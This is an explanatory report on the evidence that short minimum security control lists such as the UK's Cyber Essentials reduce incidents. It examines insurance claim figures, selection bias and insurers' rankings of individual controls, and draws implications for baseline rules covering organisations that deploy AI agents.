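# Do short lists of minimum security controls reduce incidents, and what follows for minimum standards for AI agents?

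## What a minimum control list is and how to tell whether it works

A minimum control list, or baseline, is a short list of security controls that a government, insurer or customer asks every organisation in some group to have, regardless of its particular risks. A control is any safeguard on an information system, such as a deadline for installing security updates or a login that requires a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication, or MFA). The best-known lists are national, such as the United Kingdom's Cyber Essentials, which has five controls (firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection), and Australia's Essential Eight, which has eight strategies, including MFA, backups and limits on which programs may run. Governments have begun to draft similar lists for organisations that hand work to AI agents, so it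 matters how well the older lists have worked.

### Why the lists are short and the same for everyone

The alternative to a baseline is a risk assessment, in which an organisation works out what it has to protect, who might attack it and how much harm a breach would do, then chooses controls to match. NIST, the US standards agency, combines the two. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts systems by whether a failure would do low, moderate or high harm and gives each level a predefined set of controls, which the organisation then tailors by removing, adding or adapting items. US federal systems must have a minimum set from NIST's catalogue, but NIST treats each baseline as a starting point because no single set of controls fits every situation. Short lists of the British kind mostly omit this tailoring.

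Minimum control lists are short largely because of cost. *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how its list came to have five controls. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. They decided that the list had to stop attacks that come over the internet and use publicly known tools. Industry groups suggested many more controls. The agency considered whether each would make a tangible difference against such attacks, knowing that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive, and ended up with the original five. The starting evidence was therefore expert judgement about a handful of large victims, whereas well over half of the certificates now go to micro and small organisations.

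*Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a longer list built on similar reasoning. A practice qualifies if it has shown value against common attacks, is clear, and is affordable for small organisations. CISA considers "zero trust", a design in which no user or device is trusted by default, very effective but leaves it out because it doubts that small organisations could manage it yet. CISA calls the goals "a floor—not a ceiling". They are voluntary, and the question-and-answer page for CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, which covers an earlier version, says the agency has no plans to audit anyone.

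Others do make such lists compulsory. The British government requires Cyber Essentials for certain contracts. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to meet the industry's own standard, and insurers ask about controls before they offer cover. A large customer can also require a list of controls from its suppliers. St James's Place, a British pensions company, asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to certify. A uniform list is practical for all of them because an outsider can check it at a fixed price. Some accept self-attestation, which is an organisation's own statement that it complies. Others want independent verification, in which an outside party tests whether the controls are there and working, as in Cyber Essentials Plus, the audited version of the British scheme.

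### AI agents and deployment floors

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build agents by connecting a general-purpose model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, using code that lets the model plan, act and plan again. A system that reads a supplier's email, amends the contract and approves the payment is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a purchase order is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. Copying that phrase into a rule would be risky, since an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee routinely click "approve".

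A deployment floor is a minimum set of controls that an organisation must have in place before it lets an AI agent act on real systems. An appendix to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, comes close to being one. It lists 18 "prerequisites" for using agents, but the whole document is guidance, so nobody has to meet them. An outsider could test some of the prerequisites, such as replacing long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends. Others, such as applying existing governance policies, are too vague to test. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, proposes eight requirements that a company should meet before it starts validating an agent's behaviour. One covers least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task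 needs.

### From a rule to fewer incidents

Suppose a government makes a list mandatory. Four things have to go right before incidents fall, and the fall is roughly their product:

fall in incidents ≈ share bound × share moved × share addressed × efficacy

- The share bound is the share of organisations that the rule covers.
- The share moved is the share of those organisations that the rule causes to implement the controls properly. Firms that would have had the controls anyway do not count, and neither do firms that only tick the box.
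- The share addressed is the share of incidents that the controls are meant to stop. A list aimed at attacks from the internet does little about a dishonest employee.
- Efficacy is the share of those incidents that the controls do stop where they are properly in place.

In a hypothetical example, a rule binds 90% of organisations and gets 30% of those to implement the controls properly. The controls address 70% of incidents and stop 80% of those. Incidents then fall by about 15% overall (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.151), but by 56% (0.7 × 0.8) in firms that implemented the controls because of the rule. A study of firms with well-kept controls could therefore report 56% fewer incidents while national statistics showed a 15% fall, and both could be right.

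If proper implementation rises from 30% to 90%, the overall fall in incidents rises from 15% to about 45%. If implementation stays at 30% but the controls stop every incident they address, the fall rises only to 19%. With numbers like these, a long debate about which controls belong on the list mostly focuses on the wrong factor, because implementation has a much larger effect.

The formula also separates questions that people often confuse. The share addressed and efficacy determine whether a control works where it is properly in place. The share moved measures whether requiring a control puts it in place. Whether incidents then fall depends on the whole product, so a high value for one factor doesn't show that they will.

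Several assumptions hold this up, and some are doubtful:

- The firms that the rule moves have an average number of incidents. If it mostly moves firms that attackers rarely bother with, the fall will be smaller.
- Controls work as well for a firm that acts under compulsion as for one that volunteered.
- Attackers who meet a control give up. In practice some will switch methods and others will move on to a firm outside the rule.
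- Proper implementation is a yes-or-no matter. Real controls have coverage, the share of an organisation's systems, accounts or agents to which they apply, and an attacker may need only the one administrator account that MFA missed.
- Nothing else about the threat changes in the meantime.

Decades ago, air-pollution regulators had to estimate how much of a rule's intended effect happens in practice. Before 1987, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Guidelines for Estimating and Applying Rule Effectiveness for Ozone/CO State Implementation Plan*, American states planned as if their rules for factories and other fixed sources worked fully and all the time. Experience in the 1980s showed that they did not, so the EPA told states to assume 80% effectiveness unless they had a better estimate. If a filter is supposed to remove 90% of a pollutant, 80% effectiveness means that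 it removes 72%, so 28% escapes, nearly three times the expected 10%. The 80% figure came from a survey in which several states estimated how well their own rules worked. This is thin evidence, but 80% is surely a better assumption than 100%.

An average like that can also hide large differences between industries. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants, found important reductions in printing and publishing and in pulp and paper, but little or no additional reduction in petroleum refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture.

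### Comparing organisations with and without a control

Most evidence on security controls comes from comparing organisations that have them with organisations that do not. The natural summary is the relative risk, which is the incident rate among organisations with the control divided by the rate among those without it. If 2% of organisations with a control suffer an incident in a year, against 10% of those without, the relative risk is 0.2, so the incident rate is 80% lower among organisations with the control.

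Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an incident (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) with and without the control. The two measures are nearly equal when incidents are rare but can differ widely when incidents are common. For example, incident rates of 40% with the control and 80% without it give a relative risk of 0.5 and an odds ratio of 0.17. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the relative risk will think that the control prevented 83% of incidents when it prevented half.

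NCSC states that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, which is a relative risk of 0.08. NCSC mentions no adjustment in its brochure for other differences between the two groups, and those differences alone can have a large effect. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because careful or low-risk organisations are more likely to adopt a control, not because the control works. Suppose 80% of 1,000 careful firms and 20% of 1,000 careless firms adopt a control that does nothing. If the careful firms have a 2% incident rate and the careless firms have a 10% rate, the adopters will have 36 incidents per thousand firms and the rest will have 84, a relative risk of 0.43. The useless control therefore appears as effective as the invented one above, which prevented 56% of incidents.

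Selection can also make a control look less effective than it is. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), Woods and Seymour's review of 18 studies, gives the example of financial firms, which invest in the top controls but still suffer many attacks because more criminals target them. Comparing banks with florists would therefore make good security look harmful.

One result in the same review suggests a selection effect. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without. A second login step has no obvious bearing on whether a firm can rebuild its systems without paying. The firms with MFA were probably better run in general, so some of the other benefits that studies attribute to MFA may also come from good management.

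Researchers can adjust for an organisation's size and sector, but they can seldom measure how careful it is, which is the factor they would most like to adjust for. Network scans show only internet-facing systems. Questionnaires can cover the rest but rely on the organisation's own answers. When a firm wrongly reports having a control, researchers count it as protected, which makes a working control look less effective than it is.

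Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that mandating specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Their evidence supports the first claim reasonably well. The second is an inference, because they selected studies that relate controls to incidents, whether or not firms were required to adopt those controls. They are in effect predicting that a mandate would get only a small share of firms to implement controls well, which might be wrong for a mandate with serious checking.

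A before-and-after comparison follows the same organisations over time, so differences between firms can't explain the result, but anything else that changed over the period could. St James's Place reports around 80% fewer security incidents since it asked its partners to certify. Certification may have caused the fall, but the company may also have introduced other measures in the same period. Companies also often tighten security after an unusually bad period, when incidents tend to fall anyway. A comparison group of similar firms outside the network would help. If their incidents had halved over the same months, certification might explain a fall of 60% relative to that halved level, rather than the full 80%.

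### Claims, breaches and audit scores

How well a control list appears to work depends a good deal on what the researcher counts. An insurance claim means that somebody lost money, but only insured firms make claims, and insurers settle some incidents without a formal one. The number of reported breaches depends on what the law requires firms to disclose and on what firms notice, so a control that improves detection can increase reported breaches while reducing harm. Academic studies often count infected machines, which are numerous and so make statistical analysis easier, but a security team may clean an infected machine before it causes any loss.

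The cost of each incident is a separate measure. Two insurers in Woods and Seymour's review found fewer claims among firms that had moved their email to the cloud, while IBM found that cloud migration was associated with more expensive breaches. Both findings can be true, since a firm can have fewer incidents and pay more for each.

Audit scores show whether the controls were in place on the day of the audit, on the systems the auditor examined, but they do not measure incidents. Rising scores are some evidence about the share of firms that the rule led to adopt the controls, but that evidence is weak if the firms would have improved without the rule.

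### What a trial would add

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Woods and Seymour contrast security controls with vaccines, where every trial participant gets the same product in the same dose. "Multi-factor authentication" might mean a hardware key at every login or a text message for a few administrators, so a trial would first have to define what counts as having it.

A regulator could draw lots to decide which organisations must comply this year and which next year. Chance would spread the careful firms across both groups, so any difference in incidents too large to be luck would come from the rule. Researchers would have to compare everyone the rule bound with everyone it did not yet bind, including firms that ignored it, because the firms that complied would probably be the more careful ones. On the invented figures, the bound group would have 0.3 × 0.56, or 16.8%, fewer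 incidents. If the rule affects incidents only through proper implementation, dividing 16.8% by the 30 percentage points of extra implementation gives the 56% reduction among firms that implemented the controls because of the rule. A single trial could show whether the rule changed practice, whether the controls worked and whether incidents fell.

A milder option is a staggered introduction, in which the regulator applies the rule to groups at different dates and compares those already covered with those still waiting. This is easier to defend politically because the rule eventually reaches everyone. But the comparison is more easily biased, for example if the regulator starts with the riskiest sector or the waiting firms prepare early.

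Either design needs a lot of organisations. If 5% of firms have an incident in a year and the rule cuts that by 16.8%, researchers would need about 9,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 2,800 partners of St James's Place would not be enough. Cyber Essentials, with 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025, is about the right size. If the rule got 90% of firms to adopt the controls instead of 30%, about 900 firms in each group would be enough. A poorly enforced rule is therefore both weak and hard to evaluate, and a small study that finds no effect from such a rule is very weak evidence about the controls themselves.

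## Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

Cyber Essentials launched in June 2014 and seems never to have been tested in a randomised trial. The evidence for it is mainly a paper exercise on four small firms, an insurer's claims figures, a survey of users, and the experience of one company that required its partners to adopt the scheme.

### The five controls and the two certificates

Each control has a fairly narrow purpose, as set out in DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

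- Firewalls let people on the internet reach only the network services that the organisation needs them to reach.
- Secure configuration, also known as hardening, removes or locks down unneeded features and unsafe default settings.
- User access control limits accounts to authorised people and gives each person only the access that their work requires.
- Malware protection stops known malicious programs and untrusted software from running.
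- Security update management closes known flaws for which a fix exists, normally within 14 days of the fix's release.

Cyber Essentials is designed to protect against "commodity-level" attacks. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) quotes the official definition of these as remote attacks in which somebody without a login exploits a known flaw, using tools that anyone can download or buy and little specialist knowledge. The definition excludes dishonest employees, tricks played on staff and attacks tailored to one victim. The government nevertheless promises help against "almost all cyber threats" on its overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, a much broader claim than the definition supports.

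For the basic certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, gets its board to sign off the answers and supplies supporting documents, which an assessor reviews. For Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* puts the price at £320 to £600 for the basic certificate and about £2,000 or more for Plus. The fee is often the smaller part of the cost. In an earlier survey for DSIT, the average total cost of certification ranged from £1,894 for organisations with fewer than ten staff to £31,459 for those with 250 or more.

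NCSC chose self-assessment because the security assessments then on the market could be prohibitively expensive, whereas a questionnaire with an outside review could have a fixed price. Only 1.1% of applicants now fail the basic certificate, perhaps because nearly everyone fixes their weak points before applying, or perhaps because a questionnaire makes weak points easy to overlook. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, told DSIT's researchers that when it filled in the questionnaire, it found that it already met about 90% of the requirements. When it went on to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment found faults that the company then had to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates what a test can add to a questionnaire.

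### Two hundred software flaws on four small networks

The government funded the first study of whether the controls work. Such and colleagues drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 2013 and 2014 editions of CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, and replaced any that did not suit the study. They then modelled on paper the networks of four real firms. These were a finance firm with about 20 employees, a scientific group with 20 to 25, a web developer with 10, and a hotel business that ran on one desktop computer and two laptops. The researchers judged whether each flaw applied to each network and whether the five controls would deal with it.

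They judged that the controls would fully mitigate 131 of the 200 flaws, partly mitigate 61 and do nothing about 8. Many of the flaws were in products that none of the four firms used. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) reported separately on the 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and failed against 2 (1.5%).

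The scheme's supporters usually cite the summary of the 2015 study, which found that 99% of the flaws that applied to the four firms were fully or partly mitigated. The 2019 paper gives 98.5% on the same basis. The figures probably differ because the 2019 paper counts each flaw once, while the 2015 summary seems to count it once for every network it affected. The share for the full list of 200 flaws is 96%. DSIT applies the 99% to all 200 and leaves out the word "partly".

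Of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, 38 were in that category because the firm had to wait for the software's maker to release a fix, and the flaw stayed open until then. So for more than a quarter of the flaws that applied to these firms, the controls offered protection only after a period of exposure, whose length depended on the maker.

Such and colleagues did not attack the four networks or count incidents on them, so their results do not show that attacks fell. They also gave a flaw that criminals exploit every day the same weight as one that nobody has ever used. Their sampling error of plus or minus 6.9 percentage points covers only the choice of flaws from the 10,488 in the catalogue for those years, not the choice of the four firms.

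The comparison with unprotected firms is weaker still. According to the 2015 summary, none of the flaws was mitigated without the controls, but this follows from assuming that a firm without Cyber Essentials takes no security measures. In fact, the hotel business already had automatic updates and antivirus software, and a little over half of the 17 firms that answered a wider survey managed their updates. The researchers even assumed that if the hotel business lacked the controls, the large companies running its online services lacked them too. A fair comparison would measure how much the controls add to what firms already do, and that figure would be well below 99%.

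The results also depend on what the 2019 paper calls "almost-perfect adherence" to the guidelines, including prompt installation of every update, although the paper cites research showing that people often put updates off. Some of the judgements were also generous. For example, Lenovo had installed Superfish, software that let attackers intercept encrypted connections, on some of its laptops. Normal updates did not remove it, and owners had to run a separate tool. The 2015 report still counts Superfish as fully mitigated by update management, provided that the person in charge knew about the tool.

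Using a catalogue of software flaws to test controls also affects which controls look useful. Update management helped against 87.5% of the flaws in the 2015 study, and user access control came last in the 2019 paper. A stolen password is not a software flaw and has no entry in the catalogue, so the method captures little of the benefit of controls that protect logins. Insurance brokers' rankings of individual controls are a better guide to that benefit because they draw on actual claims.

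The study is decent evidence that the controls suit the threat they were designed for. In the formula for the fall in incidents, it provides an optimistic estimate of efficacy against one class of attack. It doesn't measure how many incidents belong to that class or how many firms would implement the controls because of a rule.

### Where the 80% and 92% come from

Insurance claims are a better measure because each one involves an actual incident. The official figure for the reduction in claims has risen quickly. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Its annual review for 2023 put the reduction at 80%. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for NCSC, reported a figure of 92% by September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024).

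Ministers began citing the new figure within weeks. Clark used it in an October 2024 anniversary speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, as proof that the scheme improves security across the economy. The government was still using it in September 2026.

The best account of the 92% figure's origin is *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, NCSC's head of industry assurance, which attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names the insurer as American International Group (AIG), so the figure probably comes from AIG's records. The free policy covers up to £25,000. It is open to British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that have certified the whole organisation, and 55% of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey had taken it.

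DSIT says the 80% figure is based on claims from 2022 and compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same policy. Neither Clark nor Anne W gives a year for the 92% figure, and both describe the comparison group only as organisations "without it". None of the three gives the number of policies or claims behind either figure, or mentions matching firms by size or sector. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate either result or calculate its margin of error.

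The comparison group is odd in any case. The policy is free with a certificate, so uncertified holders presumably paid for it. They may have done so because they expected incidents, and they will remember that they are insured. Certified firms may forget about their £25,000 of cover or claim on a larger policy instead, and some of the certificate holders whom DSIT's researchers interviewed did have larger policies. Forgetting the cover or claiming elsewhere would reduce certified firms' claims on this policy without preventing any incidents.

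### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Firms that seek certification may also be more careful to begin with. Epidemiologists use a measure called the E-value to work out how strong a hidden difference of this kind would have to be to produce a result by itself. If R is 1 divided by the relative risk, then

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

An 80% reduction is a relative risk of 0.2, so R is 5 and E is about 9.5. For a 92% reduction, R is 12.5 and E is about 24.5.

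If certification did nothing and carelessness explained the whole difference in claims, careless firms would have to claim 9.5 times as often as careful ones, and carelessness would have to be 9.5 times as common among uncertified firms as among certified ones. For example, all uncertified firms might be careless, compared with about 11% of certified firms. If careful firms then made 1 claim per 1,000 policies and careless firms made 9.5, the uncertified group would make 9.5 claims per 1,000 and the certified group about 1.9, which is 80% fewer. Either ratio could be smaller if the other were larger, but neither could be smaller than R.

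In the earlier example of a useless control, careless firms had five times as many incidents as other firms, and they were four times as common among firms without the control as among firms with it. Selection that strong can make a useless certificate appear to prevent at most 60% of claims. The table applies selection of this strength to each official figure.

| Reported reduction in claims | First reported | E-value | Smallest real reduction if selection is as strong as in the example |
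|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2022 | 4.4 | None |
| 80% | 2023 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 92% | 2024 | 24.5 | 80% |

Careful management could therefore explain all of the first figure, but its effect would have to be much larger than in the example to explain the other two. However, certified firms may be more careful, work in sectors that are attacked less often and employ better IT contractors, and these hidden differences together could reach 9.5 more easily than any one of them.

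The E-value accounts only for differences between firms that affect both certification and claims, not for chance, which could have a large effect here. If certified firms made one claim in a year when they would have made twelve at the uncertified rate, that would be 92% fewer. But a group that averages between five and six claims a year will have one or none about one year in forty, so the data would also fit a true reduction of only 54%. A jump from 60% to 92% in two years is to be expected when there are few claims, although a real improvement or a change in the comparison group could also produce it.

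The calculation also doesn't cover errors in what the insurer counts. If certified firms claimed for one incident in five and the others claimed for all of theirs, equal numbers of incidents would look like an 80% reduction. If the insurer recorded who was certified at the end of the year, a firm that suffered a breach and then let its certificate lapse would count as an uncertified claimant. Figures that only ever go up also suggest that somebody may be choosing the best year, which no formula can correct.

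The comparison may also understate what the controls do, because some of the uncertified policyholders were probably well protected. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, a fifth of businesses said they followed all five controls, far more than held a certificate.

Certified firms probably do make fewer insurance claims, and the controls probably account for part of the difference. The size of that part is unknown, and "92%" is much too precise for the government's evidence.

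### What users told the government

The 2024 evaluation did not fill this gap because it measured opinions. Pye Tait decided against counting attacks because they are infrequent and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. Between October and December 2023, it surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, and then interviewed 33 of the holders. Pye Tait considered following organisations from before certification to at least a year afterwards, but chose the two surveys partly because they were quicker.

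Of the certificate holders surveyed, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. Organisations that had never been certified were almost as confident in their own defences. Among them, 92% said they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack, compared with 97% of certificate holders, and they were more likely to say they were "very confident". They were also less concerned about a successful attack in the next year, averaging 3.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.8 for certificate holders.

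DSIT interprets this as probable overconfidence among organisations that have never had to check their security. Some evidence supports that interpretation, as about half of the interviewees said certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. One large company discovered 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life that nobody had been monitoring. But the explanation also weakens the evaluation's main results, because if confidence is a poor guide to security in uncertified organisations, the 82% is poor evidence that the controls protect certified ones.

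The samples add to the problem. Certificate holders got the survey link through certification companies and newsletters, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations that had never been certified and got 491 responses. One of the most common reasons for declining was not feeling confident enough to talk about cyber security, so the organisations that responded were probably more confident than average.

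The survey also asked certificate holders how fully they would have implemented each control if they had never sought certification. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant "the full extent", the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If they are right, the scheme changed the behaviour of very few of them, and its effect on incidents is small however well the controls work. DSIT suggests that they may overestimate what they would have done, which is plausible given how many of them found security gaps they had not expected. Firewalls and malware protection, which often come built into routers and operating systems, scored above 9. Any change in behaviour is probably in secure configuration, user access and updates, which need continuing work and scored 8.4.

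The survey included a small subgroup of 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. An organisation can evidently have an elaborate security programme and still lack basic controls, which is an argument for having a short fixed list as well.

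Counting reported attacks could also have been misleading. In an earlier survey by the research company Britain Thinks, which DSIT cites, 50% of certificate holders said that attackers had targeted them in the past year, against 24% of organisations that had never been certified. This is probably because certificate holders notice more attacks, or because organisations that attract more attacks seek certification, rather than because certification doubles the risk.

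### St James's Place

Clark also said in the anniversary speech that organisations which require the certificate of third parties see fewer incidents among those third parties. The evaluation the government published the same day gives little support for this. Of certificate holders, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 35% had noticed no reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

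The main evidence for the minister's claim is the 80% fall in incidents at St James's Place, which in 2023 began requiring its partner firms to have Plus certification. This figure is separate from the 80% fewer insurance claims. Matthew Smith, the company's divisional director of cyber security, attributes the fall to the controls in an interview with IASME. He does not say how many incidents there were, what counted as one, or which months the company compared, and he mentions no control group.

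Certification was also only one part of the programme. The company sent staff to regional events, ran webinars and training, built a website about the project and hired a communications specialist to explain the risks. Partner firms heard real stories of attacks on businesses like theirs. This training may well have reduced incidents that begin with a deceptive email, which the scheme is largely not designed to stop. For the five controls alone to have caused the fall, at least 80% of the network's incidents must have been of a type that the controls can stop. That is possible, especially if many incidents involved stolen passwords, but it seems more likely that training and controls both contributed.

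On the other hand, people usually report more incidents just after security training, so the true reduction could be larger than the reported 80%. It is hard to say which bias is stronger.

The case is much better evidence on whether firms adopt controls when required to. More than 1,600 firms, some with only one or two people, passed an independent test within six months. They had a deadline, a powerful customer and a lot of help, and their systems had to pass inspection. Few governments could provide all of these conditions for every small business, so a national mandate would probably achieve less.

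St James's Place could still use its own records to check whether each partner firm's incidents fell when that firm certified, since the firms certified at different times. That pattern would be good evidence for the scheme. If incidents fell just as much at firms still waiting for their audit, the training or some outside change would be the more likely cause.

### Uptake and the 2026 rules

Uptake is growing quickly from a low level. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports 61,430 certificates between July 2025 and June 2026, 20% more than a year earlier. That total counts some organisations twice, because every holder of a Plus certificate must first obtain the basic one. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) therefore counts only the 46,245 basic certificates, 15,185 of whose holders went on to obtain Plus. Nearly three-quarters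 of the basic certificates were renewals, so about 12,000 went to newcomers.

Large organisations are far more likely than small ones to be certified. CyberSmart calculates that 52% of large employers hold a certificate, compared with 24% of medium-sized businesses, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten employees. The first three shares are nearly double those IASME reported in 2023, although the two sources may count businesses differently.

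With about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses in the country, fewer than 1% of businesses have a certificate. Even if every business faced the same risk and the 92% reduction were entirely real, the scheme would prevent less than 1% of incidents nationally. Low uptake was the main criticism at the scheme's tenth anniversary. In The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI said that low uptake made the scheme's value for money hard to judge. He thought the government had relied too much on incentives, but he was unsure whether a general mandate would be worth the cost of enforcing.

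Existing mandates clearly lead organisations to get certified. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. Muncaster reports a government statement that nobody sought a certificate in the past year because a customer had asked for one. That is very hard to reconcile with the survey or with St James's Place, and a gap in the data seems the most likely explanation.

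The government has also made the certificate harder to obtain. Under requirements in force since April 2026, an applicant fails automatically for not using MFA where the scheme requires it or for installing security updates late. Kehoe (2026), in *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*, presents the change as an attempt to enforce real security. Good answers elsewhere can't make up for either failure, which is sensible because a single gap in these controls may be enough for an attacker.

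Installing updates quickly may soon matter more than it did when Such and colleagues did their study. According to CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026), NCSC expects advanced AI models to make it easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses, and its advice includes patching rapidly. If attackers can use a new flaw within days, a firm that takes the full 14 days to install each fix may comply with the scheme but still be exposed for most of the dangerous period.

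For the basic certificate, the stricter rule still relies on the applicant's own answers. An honest firm without MFA now has to install it or fail, but a firm that wrongly believes it has MFA everywhere will pass as before. If the failure rate stays near 1%, firms may have fixed the problem or may have learned which answer to give. Comparing Plus applicants' questionnaires with what the assessors then find would help show which.

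The new rules also make it possible to measure their effect on incidents. Certificates last a year, so a firm that renewed in March 2026 can stay under the old rules until the following spring, while one that renewed in May faced the new ones immediately. The two groups should be much alike, apart from firms that renewed early to avoid the change. The insurer could compare their claims over the months when only one group was under the new rules. It would probably need several months of renewals from before and after the change, since roughly 3,900 organisations certify in an average month and few will ever claim.

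## Insurers' data and the research on individual controls

The claims figures for Cyber Essentials cover all five controls together, so they can't show which ones matter. Insurers and brokers are better placed to find out, because they ask customers detailed questions about their security and later learn which customers had an incident. Their data also supply much of the evidence for Woods and Seymour's argument against making specific controls compulsory.

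### How Marsh McLennan scored each control

One of the most detailed rankings is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance broker published in 2023. Its analysts matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with a year of US claims records, from November 2020 to November 2021. They reduced each answer to a yes or a no, then calculated what they called the signal strength of each question:

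signal strength = event rate among firms answering "no" ÷ event rate among firms answering "yes"

Signal strength is the inverse of relative risk, so a signal strength of 2 means that firms with the control had half as many events as firms without it. The analysts counted both paid claims and "notices of circumstances" as events. A firm files such a notice to tell its insurer about a problem that caused no insured loss. In the year of the study, 9.6% of firms had an event.

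| Control | Signal strength | Firms that said they had it | Largest possible fall in events if every firm had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce and reapply secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Privileged access: central management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
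| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

Marsh McLennan did not calculate the last column, which follows from the two before it. If m is the share of firms missing a control and S is its signal strength, the fall in events from giving it to every firm is

m(S − 1) ÷ (1 + m(S − 1))

provided that the control causes the whole difference in event rates. That assumption is generous, but the column shows how much a ranking for policymakers can differ from a ranking for firms. Hardening has by far the strongest signal, yet a rule requiring it would have little left to do, because 96% of firms said they had it already. Managing administrator rights and patching faster have weaker signals but far more room for improvement. The falls overlap, since the same firms often lack several controls, so adding them up would count some events twice.

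The two patching rows suggest that signal strength partly reflects how good a firm's IT department is. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, and a firm that aims to fix high-severity flaws within a week surely aims to fix critical ones as quickly. But the target for high-severity flaws has the stronger signal, probably because only very well-run firms set it. Both rows also record how quickly firms aimed to patch, not how quickly they did.

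### Forty firms without hardening

The figure of 5.58 depends on the 4% of firms that lacked hardening, and Marsh McLennan does not give the number of firms in the study. If there were 1,000 firms, 40 would have lacked the control. At an overall event rate of 9.6%, about 18 of those 40 would have had an event, compared with 78 of the other 960. The ratio would then be 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 8.3. One event fewer among the 40 would lower the ratio to 5.2.

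The ratio would be much less certain if only actual claims counted. Coalition, a cyber insurer, had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At a rate of about 2%, a ratio of 5.6 might come from 4 claims among the 40 firms and 17 among the 960. The confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 2 to 16, and one fewer claim among the 40 would lower the ratio to 4.2.

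Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, and selection is the bigger worry. On these figures, 45% of the firms without hardening had an event in a single year, which is very high. A firm that couldn't apply a setting to all its computers in 2020 probably had many other security gaps. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so the 5.58 includes the effect of those gaps too.

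If selection is as strong as in the earlier example of a useless control, it can produce a signal strength of up to 2.5 by itself. Hardening would still have a real ratio of at least 2.2, and privileged access one of about 1.2, but selection alone could account for every other figure in the table.

### Why MFA protects accounts better than firms

Insurers have long treated MFA as one of the most important controls, but it did badly in the 2023 analysis. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most critical data and systems. Taken literally, the last two figures mean that firms with MFA had more events. Marsh McLennan sensibly interprets them as no discernible effect, but then 1.25 is weak evidence of a benefit, since it is not much further from 1. Firms that used MFA for all three purposes did better, with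 a signal strength of 1.44, or 31% fewer events.

Studies of individual accounts find far larger effects. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* cites Meyer and colleagues, who found that MFA cut the risk of compromise for Microsoft business accounts by 99%. It also cites a study of Google accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, in which a prompt on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Microsoft and Google were in effect evaluating their own products, but bias seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 31% and 99%.

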